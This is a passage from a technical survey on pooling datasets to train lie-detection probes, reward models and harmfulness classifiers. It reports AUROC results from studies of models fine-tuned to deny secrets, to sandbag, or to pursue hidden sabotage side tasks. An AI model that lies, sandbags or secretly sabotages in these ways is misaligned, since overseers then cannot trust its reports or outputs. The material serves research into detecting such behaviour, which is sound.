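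| Detector | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained liars | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Some of this loss comes from thresholds. The instruction-pair probe still ranked a lie above an honest answer three times out of four, but its balanced accuracy was close to chance because its threshold, set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, did not suit these models. The language model that reads the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, though Cooney and colleagues note that they selected examples where the reasoning revealed the belief.

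When Cooney and colleagues replaced the instruction-pair probe's training data with the more varied instructions from Natarajan and colleagues, the probe's median balanced accuracy on the prompted lies fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81.

Hollinsworth and colleagues later did much better with some of the same models. They tested seven kinds of secret-keeping model from Cooney and colleagues and an eighth of their own, comparing false denials of the model's real secret with true denials of secrets it did not have. Probes trained on their 28 families of falsehoods had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight, and a median of 0.908. These probes were also more complex, combining six layers and many tokens, so the pooled data may not explain all of the improvement. The probes also did not clearly beat the much simpler method of asking the model whether it had been truthful and comparing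 the probabilities of its two possible replies, which had a median of 0.913.

### Whether size or contents matter more

Hollinsworth and colleagues report the main counterexample to the finding that more data does not help with unseen lies. They trained probes on written conversations and tested them on sabotage by AI agents, which carry out a user's task while secretly pursuing a harmful side task. After each of the agent's steps, they posed a question about whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and applied the probe to the activations on that question. On three large models, performance kept improving as the training set grew from 3,000 to 153,000 examples, although the last fourfold increase added at most 0.01 to the AUROC on Qwen3.5-397B.

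They also held the number of examples fixed and varied the number of families. With 39,000 examples, drawing on 28 families instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. With 6,000 examples, using more than one family often helped, by up to 0.05. The number of examples seemed to matter more than the number of families, though one might expect the opposite if pooling works by cancelling out each source's quirks.

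The way they built the data may explain this. In 19 of the 28 families, they took an existing conversation and added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by a yes or a no. The label depends only on whether this last reply is true. The reply can be honest after a lie or false after an honest answer, so neither an earlier lie nor a final "yes" helps a probe predict the label. They also made lies and honest replies equally common and similar in length. A single family built this way already rules out several misleading cues, so adding more such families might not rule out many others.

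von Klinski and colleagues tested the role of such cues more directly. They had three models answer factual questions as a normal assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a British wizard. The dataset has 8,916 responses. Most earlier probes separated the true answers from the false ones fairly well, with AUROCs from 0.86 to 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But every false answer followed a character's prompt and every true one followed the assistant's, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt.

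Their *shared-persona* test, the harder test mentioned earlier, removes this cue by placing both answers after the character's prompt. There, the true answer is also the less likely one and the one that departs from the instructions. Three further tests each reverse one possible cue:

- In the *likelihood* test, the model sees a quiz that rewards wrong answers, until a wrong answer becomes the more probable continuation.
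- In the *persona-belief* test, the model plays someone who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, but the prompt allows it to give either answer.
- The *compliance* test is the bracket test described earlier.

The table shows AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B. The last two probes were trained on simple statements of fact, but only the last was also trained on questions with instructions to give a false answer.

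| Training data | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DolusChat (129,776 responses) | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Did you lie?" questions | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Instruction pairs | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Simple facts | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Simple facts and counterexamples | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

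In one counterexample, the system prompt says to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set includes both replies, with "Yes" labeled honest and "No" labeled deceptive. The models assigned more than 99% probability to the obedient false answer, so these examples separate truth from likelihood as well as from obedience.

The perfect scores on likelihood, persona belief and compliance are unsurprising, since the training set targets all three cues. The shared-persona result is better evidence because the training data contain no characters, but it is still not independent, since that test also reverses likelihood and obedience. All the test questions have short answers that amount to yes or no, so these results do not show that the probe would detect sandbagging or a concealed trade.

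The counterexamples do seem to be responsible for the improvement, because the probe scored almost the same under a shared persona (0.975) without the third topic, chemical symbols. But the choice of token mattered more than any data. An earlier version of the probe that read the last token of a bare statement scored 0.607, and reading the end-of-turn marker instead raised this to 0.898. For compliance, the same change only raised the score from 0.070 to 0.164.

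DolusChat shows that a large dataset can remove some misleading cues but leave another intact. Its honest and dishonest responses follow the same prompts, so a probe cannot learn to tell them apart by the prompt. Probes trained on it held up well under a shared persona on all three models. On compliance, the probe scored 0.032 on Llama, while the same kind of probe scored 0.989 on Gemma 3 27B and 0.355 on Gemma 4 31B. The language model, as well as the training data, affects which cue a probe picks up, so a team that changes models has to repeat these tests.

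Passing the single-cue tests is not enough either. On Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three of them but only 0.171 under a shared persona. Some other cue must be causing the low score, but von Klinski and colleagues have not identified it.

### Telling a missing signal from a misleading cue

A leave-one-source-out test can show that a detector fails on a new kind of lie, but not why. The activations it reads may hold no usable signal for that lie, or training may have taught it to rely on something else. Counterexamples can fix what the detector learned to rely on, but they can't supply a signal that the activations lack. That may require reading another layer or using a different kind of monitor.

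The simplest check is to train a specialist probe on some labelled examples of the new kind of lie, using the same layer and tokens, and test it on the rest. Moustafa and colleagues did this with the Liars' Bench dataset in which models falsely deny hazardous knowledge. At the deeper of their two layers, a probe that read the activations after a follow-up question scored 0.12 when trained on other data. A new probe trained on half of the dataset scored 0.95 on the other half, so the activations clearly contained the information needed to detect these lies. The score of 0.12 is so far below chance that it also suggests the first probe relied on a misleading cue.

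*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* tests whether the original training data could have produced a better probe. A probe trained on role-play scored 0.606 on sandbagging, while one trained on sandbagging scored 0.869. The paper then splits the activations into principal components, the directions along which the role-play activations vary most, and trains new probes on role-play using only some of them. A probe using about 14 well-chosen components scored 0.832 on sandbagging, so most of the first probe's failure came from the weights it put on the other components.

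That selection used the test domain. A search algorithm added whichever component most improved the score on labelled sandbagging examples, and although the final score came from examples it had not used, the paper rightly treats the result as an upper bound. The method mentioned earlier, in which a language model picks the components, needed no labelled examples from the test domains and reached 0.662. But its choice of layer relied on earlier tests by Ying and colleagues of how well probes transferred between domains, including insider trading and sandbagging. A builder with no examples of the new lie should expect a score closer to 0.662 than to 0.832. Keeping only the components that the probe weighted most heavily gave no better transfer than using all of them.

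A specialist's success can also be misleading, because the specialist may have learned a quirk of the new dataset, such as lies about hazardous knowledge more often denying knowledge of something. A safer test uses the same answers in two contexts, one where the suspected cue indicates the correct label and one where it indicates the wrong one.

The two scores also give a rough estimate of how much the detector relies on each. Suppose the truth contributes t to the gap between honest and false answers, and the cue contributes c, both in units of noise. The gap is t + c when they agree and t − c when they conflict. Inverting the earlier formula for normally distributed scores, an AUROC of A corresponds to a gap of d = √2 Φ⁻¹(A). Then

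t = ( d(agree) + d(conflict) ) / 2

c = ( d(agree) − d(conflict) ) / 2

von Klinski and colleagues provide the necessary scores, since they also placed both answers after the ordinary assistant's prompt, where the true answer is the likely and obedient one. The last two columns apply the formulas to their results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data | AUROC, assistant's prompt | AUROC, character's prompt | Truth (t) | Cues (c) |
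|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Did you lie?" questions | 0.991 | 0.328 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Instruction pairs | 0.819 | 0.438 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| DolusChat | 0.986 | 0.901 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Simple facts and counterexamples | 0.978 | 0.976 | 2.8 | 0.0 |

By this estimate, the "did you lie?" probe picks up the truth well enough to reach an AUROC of about 0.83 if the cues were absent, but the cues have a larger effect on its score. The instruction-pair probe picks up much less of the truth and would reach about 0.65 without the cues. The estimate assumes that the cues are equally strong under both prompts, which is unlikely to be exactly true, and it treats likelihood, obedience and any unknown cue as a single cue.

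If the specialist fails too, the model may not hold the belief that the label assumes. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probe on a model that Cooney and colleagues had trained to do badly at maths questions in English. The probe barely distinguished the model's denials from honest ones, with an AUROC of 0.63. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the model underperforming. They take this as evidence that the model did not always believe it had the secret goal. If so, the denials it made without that belief were not lies, and their labels were wrong.

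Cooney and colleagues used a similar comparison to test whether fine-tuning had hidden the signal. They put the same secret about the user's gender in the original models' system prompt instead of training it in. The "did you lie?" probe then scored 0.90 to 0.93, so its failure on the trained models probably came from the fine-tuning. The instruction-pair probe did poorly even with the secret in the prompt, which suggests that it never learned to detect this kind of lie. More varied training data might help the instruction-pair probe, but improving the "did you lie?" probe would probably require examples of lies from fine-tuned models.

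## Reward models trained on many preference datasets

Preference data are harder to pool than examples of lies in one respect. Two annotators can both follow their instructions and still choose different answers from the same pair, because one was looking for the more helpful answer and the other for the less harmful one. Preference datasets usually record the choice but not the criterion, so a reward model trained on several of these datasets gets opposite labels for similar pairs, with nothing in its input to explain the difference.

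### Hidden goals and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that influences an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. It could be the annotator's income, the goal they had in mind or even the day of the week. They prove that ordinary Bradley-Terry training then ranks answers by a voting rule called the *Borda count*, which is an answer's average chance of winning a comparison:

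BC(a) = (1/N) Σ_b P(a beats b)

Here b runs over all N possible answers, and an answer ties with itself, which counts as one half.

Training adjusts an answer's score until its predicted win rate, averaged over all opponents, matches its win rate in the data. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so the scores must rank answers in the same order as their average win rates.

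Suppose annotators compare three answers to a question about mixing cleaning products, with 60% judging helpfulness and 40% judging harmlessness. The values in the table are invented.

| Answer | Value by helpfulness | Value by harmlessness | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with a dangerous detail | 3 | −10 | −2.2 | 0.57 |
| Partial answer with a warning | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
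| Refusal | 0 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.43 |

The dangerous answer has the lowest average value, but it has the highest Borda count because it wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. A comparison records which answer an annotator chose, but not how strongly they objected to the other one.

The Borda count can also go against the majority. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer a safe answer to a risky one, and the other 45% prefer the risky one. With only these two answers in the data, the safe answer scores higher. Then a new source adds a rambling version of the risky answer, which everyone ranks just below the original. The safe answer wins 55% of its comparisons with either version, for a Borda count of 0.53. But the risky answer wins every comparison with its rambling version, which raises its Borda count to 0.65. A new source can therefore reverse the ranking of two answers even if it contains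 no comparisons between them.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model that can give any answer any score. Real datasets often have only two answers per prompt, so the theorem indicates the direction of the problem but does not forecast it exactly. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. The two rankings do agree when the hidden influences add the same kind of independent random noise to every answer. With enough data, careless annotators therefore do less damage than careful annotators who have different goals.

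They tested the effect on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged about half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both. The *jailbreak rate* in the table is the share of jailbreak prompts for which the model scored a harmful response above a safe one.

| Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
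|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model did worse than each specialist at that specialist's task, even though it had about twice as much data, so there was negative transfer in both directions. A team that needs one model for both tasks might still choose the pooled one, since the harmlessness specialist is no better than guessing at helpfulness.

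Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of values for each answer instead of a single number. In one version, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and the probability that answer a beats answer b is

Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²) )

An answer that divides the annotators should get a large s. The method estimated that the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in value for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A team could use such a drop as a warning that its sources reflect different goals. A second version of the method reduced the jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4% when the researchers ranked answers by the bottom 1% of their predicted range, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The reduced rate is still well above the harmlessness specialist's 3.7%.

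### Why recording the goal may not be enough

Recording each annotator's goal and giving it to the reward model does not always solve the problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, explain that the people who write the prompts often judge the answers too. A doctor asks more specialised medical questions than other users, and may also prefer more technical answers. Expertise then affects both the prompt and the preference, which makes it a *confounder*. Few laypeople in the data have judged answers to specialised questions, so there is little evidence of what they would prefer.

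Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with a version of HH-RLHF to which Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels, so that both kinds of prompt had annotations for both goals. They built six training sets that differed in how often the goal matched the kind of prompt, from half the time to always, and told the reward models which goal applied. When the two always matched, as in the original dataset, accuracy on mismatched cases fell to just below 55%. The models had probably learned to infer the goal from the prompt, since the stated goal added no information in training.

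Accuracy on mismatched cases improved as the training data included more of them. It improved further when the model had a separate output layer for each goal, and again when the researchers penalised the shared layers for encoding which goal applied. But none of these designs solved the problem when the training data had no mismatched cases. Combining helpfulness judgements on ordinary questions with harmlessness judgements on dangerous ones produces a dataset with no such cases, and adding more data of either kind won't supply them. Annotators could supply them by judging some dangerous questions by helpfulness and some ordinary ones by harmlessness.

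A similar problem can arise with a single goal. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar generated preferences between answers from the UltraFeedback dataset, giving three quarters of the weight to following instructions and one quarter to truthfulness. Raising the correlation between these qualities from 0 to 0.9 in the training data lowered accuracy only slightly on similar test data, from 69.3% to 67.6%. On test data where the correlation was negative, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63. Pooling could help here by adding a second source in which truthful answers often ignore the instructions, so that the model would learn which quality matters more.

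### Five datasets and four sizes of model

Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) made an early direct comparison of single-source and pooled reward models in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*. They used the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF, conversations from OASST1, answers based on web searches from WebGPT, and summaries from an OpenAI dataset. They trained reward models on each dataset and on a mixture with about 40,000 pairs from each, repeating pairs from the smaller datasets. The table shows the accuracy of the model trained on the mixture minus that of the best single-dataset model, in percentage points.

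| Test data | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −2.8 | −1.6 | −1.0 | −1.4 |
| Harmlessness | −4.5 | −4.1 | −2.1 | −0.9 |
| OASST1 | −2.3 | +2.5 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| WebGPT | +0.3 | −0.5 | +4.9 | +4.9 |
| Summaries | −5.1 | −3.4 | +0.7 | −1.6 |
| Mean | −2.9 | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.1 |

(The means come from the five rows. The averages that Zeng and colleagues print differ slightly and show a loss of 0.6 points for the largest model.)

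Pooling clearly hurt the smallest model. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on pooled data beat the best single-source model on three of the five test sets, but only its gain of 4.9 points on WebGPT is convincing. The other two gains, of 1.0 and 0.7 points, could easily be noise, because the test sets have only 901 to 2,352 pairs, which gives each accuracy a standard error of 1 to 1.6 points. The WebGPT gain also recurs in the 13-billion-parameter model. WebGPT is the smallest of the datasets, with 17,106 training pairs, so it had the most to gain from other sources.

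Zeng and colleagues conclude that larger models have enough capacity to accommodate different preferences. This is plausible, since a larger model may be better at recognising which dataset a pair came from and switching rules accordingly, but their evidence is mixed. The two smaller models are from the Pythia family and the two larger ones from Llama 2, so the difference between them may reflect better pretraining as well as size. Doubling the size halved the average loss within Pythia, but nearly doubling it within Llama 2 removed most of the average gain. Pooling conflicting preferences may require a certain capacity, but past some point more doesn't seem to help.

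When Zeng and colleagues simply averaged the scores of the five single-source models, accuracy was only 53% to 58%, far worse than with pooling. The models use different scales, and some apply conflicting standards for what makes an answer better.

Pooling also damaged *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A reward model's confidence in a comparison is the Bradley-Terry probability it gives to the answer it ranks higher. Zeng and colleagues sorted the comparisons into ten bins by confidence and measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in each:

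ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · | accuracy_m − confidence_m |

where n_m is the number of comparisons in bin m and n is the total. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this expected calibration error rose from 0.033 with single datasets to 0.057 with the mixture, although accuracy was slightly higher. For the 13-billion-parameter model, it doubled from 0.028 to 0.056. A team that only compares accuracy would miss this. It matters when the size of a reward affects training, or when a monitor uses a threshold on the score.

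### Reweighting datasets during training

To reduce the damage, Zeng and colleagues propose MORE, short for Multi-Objective Reward learning. Ordinary pooling gives each dataset a fixed weight in proportion to its share of the pairs. MORE chooses new weights for every batch, in four steps:

1. Draw a batch with the same number of pairs from each dataset. Zeng and colleagues used 16 from each of the five.
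2. For each dataset, compute the gradient of the loss, which shows how its pairs would change the model. To save computation, MORE does this only for the final layer, which turns the model's internal features into a reward.
3. Find the weights λ₁ to λ₅, none negative and adding up to 1, that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

   minimise ‖ λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + … + λ₅g₅ ‖²

4. Multiply each dataset's loss by its weight, add them up and update the whole model.

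Suppose there are only two datasets, with gradients (4, 1) and (−1, 1). Their first entries have opposite signs, and their second entries are the same. Equal weights would give a combined gradient of (1.5, 1), whose first entry has the same sign as the first dataset's. MORE gives the datasets weights of 0.2 and 0.8, so the first entries cancel and the combined gradient is (0, 1).

This rule also gives more weight to datasets with short gradients, even when the gradients don't conflict. If two gradients are perpendicular and one is twice as long, the dataset with the longer gradient gets a quarter of the other's weight. That could slow learning from a dataset the model has not yet fitted.

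Compared with ordinary pooling, MORE changed average accuracy by less than one point and improved calibration. Calibration error fell from 0.054 to 0.036 for the smallest model, matching the error from training on single datasets, and from 0.057 to 0.046 for the 7-billion-parameter model. To test whether this affected chatbot training, Zeng and colleagues had a chatbot write four responses to each prompt and trained it on the one with the highest reward. When the 7-billion-parameter reward models scored the responses, GPT-4 preferred the chatbot trained with MORE in 45% of comparisons and the one trained with the ordinary pooled model in 32%. The rest were ties.

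### More pairs or better labels

Later work suggests that choosing and correcting the data matters more than weighting the datasets. For *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) collected 378,000 pairs from seven public datasets. About 93% of the pairs came from Magpie, a family of synthetic data. They kept only the Magpie pairs that an existing reward model rated highly, taking more from mathematics and coding than from other subjects, and filtered the safety data separately. This left about 80,000 pairs. The table compares average scores on RewardBench, a benchmark that covers chat, reasoning and safety.

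| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Another team's pool of 700,000 pairs | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| All 378,000 pairs | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| The selected 80,000 pairs | 92.5 | 93.8 |

The smallest set did best, but most of its lead over the largest came from using different sources. Selecting pairs within the seven datasets added only 0.7 to 1.2 points. The largest set was better for ordinary chat, where the Llama model scored 98.0 with it and 95.8 with the smallest, but much worse for difficult chat comparisons, where the scores were 67.3 and 87.3.

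RewardBench's developers then found that about 5,000 prompts in the selected data might overlap with their test. The overlap does not seem to explain the result, because both models' average scores rose by about half a point after Liu and colleagues removed the overlapping pairs, and the pool of 700,000 overlapped with even more of the test prompts.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues curated a far larger pool, keeping 26 million of 40 million pairs. In the first stage, people checked a small share of the labels using search engines and language models. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. After each round, the researchers trained a reward model, tested it on the human-checked pairs and looked for more pairs like the ones it got wrong. In the second stage, reward models from the first stage automatically filtered the remaining millions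 of pairs. At release, the resulting 8-billion-parameter model ranked first among open reward models on all seven benchmarks the researchers used. It averaged 85.8, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier model, which had 70 billion parameters.

To separate the effects of data volume and label quality, they tracked an early version of the project, with 16 million pairs, over eight rounds of the first stage. At each round, they trained reward models on all the pairs collected so far and varied how they handled the labels.

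| Treatment of the labels | Score at the start | Score after round 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by language models and a reward model alone | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, wrong labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Scores kept rising as data was added with corrected labels, but more data hardly helped with the original labels. Adding 12 million pairs with original labels in the second stage brought no improvement over the starting model. Better data can also make up for having much less of it, since a model trained on 1.8% of the curated pairs, about 290,000, already beat the best earlier open model.

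A smaller experiment shows what made the human labels useful. The same annotators labelled three similar subsets of the data. Before this labelling, reward models trained on the three subsets scored within 0.6 points of each other. From a baseline of 71.0, the score rose to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, to 72.1 when they also saw a description of the task and of what a good answer would need, and to 74.2 when they had the full instructions, plus search engines and language models to check facts. Most of the gain therefore came from giving annotators shared guidance and the tools to apply it, rather than from human involvement alone.

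The prompts and answers in *Skywork-Reward-V2* came from over 40 sources, but its curation brought their labels closer to one standard. Its success therefore shows that pooling varied inputs can help, but it doesn't show that pooling conflicting labels can. Liu and colleagues also mention an early observation that reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn superficial cues such as text formatting. Writing down the preference behind each pair helped avoid this, though they consider the finding under-studied.

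They also trained a reward model on each of 39 public datasets without curation, and another on all of them combined. Some of the 39 are themselves mixtures. The model trained on the combined data averaged 68.9 over the seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset. A different dataset came first on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Best single dataset | Its score | All datasets combined |
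|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Infinity-Preference | 88.1 | 79.5 |
| RewardBench 2 | OLMo 2 1B preference mix | 66.7 | 65.8 |
| PPE, human preferences | Arena 100K | 69.4 | 65.5 |
| PPE, correctness | UltraInteract | 64.4 | 63.3 |
| RMB | COIG-P | 74.2 | 73.7 |
| RM-Bench | RLHFlow mix with safety data | 73.5 | 70.2 |
| JudgeBench | Tulu 2.5 | 67.9 | 64.0 |

Choosing the best dataset for each benchmark would give an average of 72.0, which is 3.1 points more than the combination. Part of that lead is luck, since each winner is the best of 39. But models also learn different things from different datasets. The model trained on votes from Arena was the best at predicting human preferences, but it scored only 58.4 on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can judge content when style favors the worse response.

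### Where mixing helped

Mixing data has helped most clearly when the data cover different types of task. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model on 317,000 preference pairs covering written answers, answers about images, generated images and generated videos. The model scored 65.4% across nine types of task, compared with 57.1% for a model trained only on written answers, 58.8% for one trained only on answers about images, and 57.5% for one trained only on generated images and videos.

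Much of this gap reflects the mixture's broader coverage, since a model trained only on written answers does badly at judging videos. The single model trained on the full mixture roughly matched a well-chosen set of specialists. If a team could pick the best of the three narrower models for each task, the average would be 64.8%, about half a point below the full mixture. The specialist in generated images and videos beat the mixture by less than a point on its own two tasks.

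The model trained on the full mixture was also tested on five types of task absent from its training data, which were audio understanding, audio generation, 3D objects, questions about videos, and image editing. It beat all three narrower models on the first four, with leads of 0.3 to 2.7 points, and lost to one of them on image editing.

Jin and colleagues also made the goal explicit in 69,000 of their pairs by including a written criterion for judging the answers in the input. Without these pairs, the overall score fell from 65.4% to 58.7%, and the score on written answers fell from 75.3% to 54.9%. The benchmark favors models trained this way because it states a criterion for every comparison, but stating the criterion is still one way to deal with hidden goals.

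Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *OpenGenAlign*, kept the labelling standard nearly constant while varying the task. They collected 11,000 pairs each for answering questions from web pages, describing restaurants from structured data, and summarising news. OpenAI's o3 model compared the answers in every task by the same criteria, such as invented facts and completeness, plus source citation for the web questions. A single reward model trained on all three tasks reached 85.9% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for the best existing reward model they tested. One model can therefore learn the three tasks together, but this comparison does not show that pooling helped, because the existing models had not trained on these data. They also report that combining their pairs with reward data from other domains improved performance.

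Differences in dataset size limit what all these comparisons can establish. In the experiments by Siththaranjan and colleagues and by Zeng and colleagues, the pools were larger than the single datasets, so a shortage of data can't explain why the pools did worse. The pool in *Omni-Reward* was also larger, so its gains could come partly from having more pairs. *Skywork-Reward* compared pools of very different sizes, and the smallest performed best. The experiment with three groups of human labels comes closest to holding the data constant, but it varied the labelling and not the number of sources. Separating the effect of mixing from the effect of size would require the comparison described earlier, with the pool cut to the size of a single dataset.

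### Adding safety data to general preferences

Developers now routinely train reward models on safety data alongside other preference data. For example, *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) uses 30,000 examples from five datasets to train reward models that write out their reasoning. The datasets cover chat, coding, mathematics, instruction-following and safety. The reward model in *Pragma-VL* (2026) judges answers about images. It has parallel output layers on a shared network and learns from judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness.

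A reward model trained only on safety data can do worse than chance on other kinds of comparisons. Of the 39 datasets compared, a set of harmlessness judgements derived from HH-RLHF had the lowest average score. The model trained on it agreed with human preferences in only 41.9% of general comparisons, where guessing would give 50%, probably because it had learned to favour refusals and evasive answers.

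Safety data can help in a broader mixture. The same comparison includes two versions of a mixture by the group RLHFlow. The version with safety data averaged 68.9, and the version without it averaged 66.2. Including safety data improved results on five benchmarks, with the largest gain on RM-Bench (73.5 against 64.4), but results were worse on the two that focus on correct answers. The two versions may also differ slightly in size.

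For *Skywork-Reward*, Liu and colleagues took prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, and ranked refusals above compliance for harmful prompts and compliance above refusals for harmless ones. When they added the pairs with adversarial prompts, the reward model lost more general ability than it gained in safety. When they kept only the adversarial pairs that an earlier version of the model had ranked correctly, safety scores improved with a negligible effect on general ability. This filter probably removed many wrong labels, but it also removed every pair that contradicted the earlier model, including any that would have corrected its mistakes. A team that uses it should therefore test separately on difficult attacks.

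A model's size may again affect how well it can learn an added goal. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) mixes preferences for protecting private information into helpfulness and harmlessness data. As the share of privacy data rose, accuracy on harmlessness fell steadily in a Gemma model with 270 million parameters but not in one with 2 billion. Helpfulness stayed roughly stable in both. Training always lasted 100 steps, so each added privacy example replaced another example, and the small model's accuracy may have fallen simply because it saw less harmlessness data. The two models also belong to different generations of Gemma, so the effect of size remains a hypothesis.

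## Harmfulness classifiers trained under different definitions of harm

Harmfulness datasets usually come with a written policy, unlike preference datasets, which rarely record the criteria their annotators used. A developer who wants to pool several harmfulness datasets can find many of the conflicts between them by reading their policies.

In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had annotators label the same images under five policies. A photograph of a couple kissing is safe under the most permissive policy, which allows all expression, including adult content. It is also safe under a second policy, which bans extreme violence, the glorification of self-harm and the desecration of national symbols but has no rules on sexual content. It is unsafe under the strictest policy, which prohibits any image of a kiss. The share of all images labeled unsafe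 ranges from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest. Piao and colleagues deliberately made the extreme policies odd to test whether a classifier follows the policy it receives, so real policies presumably differ less.

Definitions of harm also conflict over ordinary text such as insults. HaloGuard, which the company Astroware AI describes in *HALOGUARD 1.0* (2026), screens users' requests before they reach a chatbot. Its policy counts a message containing only an insult as safe, because the user has not asked for help with anything harmful. RTP-LX, a multilingual dataset for detecting toxic language, labels such insults as toxic. Pooling data labelled in these two ways would give the same insult conflicting labels.

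### The lowest error one classifier can reach

Suppose two sources label the same 1,000 messages and disagree about 100 of them. The pool then has 2,000 labels. A classifier gives one answer to each disputed message, which matches one source's label and contradicts the other's. It therefore makes at least 100 errors in 2,000, or 5%, even if it gets every undisputed message right. More generally, if the sources disagree on a share c of messages and source A supplies a share w of the labels,

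lowest possible error on the pool = c × min(w, 1 − w)

Like λ in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, this limit does not shrink with more data. (Here λ would be at least 10%, because it adds up the errors on the two sources instead of averaging them.)

A classifier can have a low error on the pool but a high error for one source. If source A supplies 90% of the labels, the lowest possible error on the pool falls to 1%. The classifier reaches it by matching A's label on every disputed message, so it is wrong about 10% of messages under B's policy.

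Using a different threshold for each policy gets around the limit when one policy is simply stricter than the other. Suppose B forbids everything that A forbids, plus another 10% of messages. A classifier trained on equal amounts of data labeled under each policy will give scores near 1 to messages that both forbid, near 0.5 to the disputed ones and near 0 to the rest. A threshold of 0.75 then reproduces A's labels, and a threshold of 0.25 reproduces B's. Similarly, a strict platform can treat Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdict as unsafe, while a lenient one can treat it as safe. Thresholds don't help if each policy forbids something the other allows, because both kinds of disputed message get scores near 0.5.

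### How often groups of raters disagree

A disagreement rate of 10% is realistic, at least if disagreement is defined generously. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) sorts countries into four groups using two scales from the World Values Survey, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression. It classes an item as culturally sensitive if a majority in exactly one group would probably judge it unsafe. In the four largest datasets it could test, 11% to 14% of items qualified. One was a comment asking how many decades the Catholic Church would need "to wise up". None of the eight raters from secular countries that value self-expression found it offensive, but all five from traditional countries that value self-expression did.

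Some of these disagreements must be due to chance. If only two groups have enough raters, an item can count as sensitive when two of three raters in one group call it unsafe and none of the three in the other do. When Saakyan and colleagues raised the required probability from 0.5 to 0.7, the average share of sensitive items across six datasets fell from 10.5% to 3.4%.

The groups seem to differ in more than strictness. If strictness were the only difference, only the strictest group would ever object alone. In D3, a dataset of offensiveness ratings, each of the four groups objected alone to some items (289, 126, 58 and 12). Chance could explain the smallest count, but probably not the larger ones, so changing a threshold would not satisfy all four groups.

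### Transfer between datasets

Earlier cross-dataset studies of hate-speech and toxicity classifiers, such as one by Fortuna and colleagues in 2021, found that transfer depended on how closely the label definitions matched. More recently, Saakyan and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on D3 and tested them on CREHate, a dataset of hateful posts, and DICES-990, a dataset of conversations with chatbots. With one exception, the models did not clearly beat a rule that labels everything unsafe. Training on all three datasets together did not conclusively improve performance.

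Cultural disagreement can't explain the failure to separate safe from unsafe items, because the researchers kept only items on which all groups agreed. More likely causes are differences in the questions raters answered, differences in the kinds of text, and a shortage of data. The balanced training sets had 620 examples from D3, 222 from CREHate and 114 from DICES-990. The DICES-990 test set had only 36 examples, so an accuracy near 50% would have a standard error of about 8 points. Pooling could therefore have improved accuracy by several points without the improvement being detectable.

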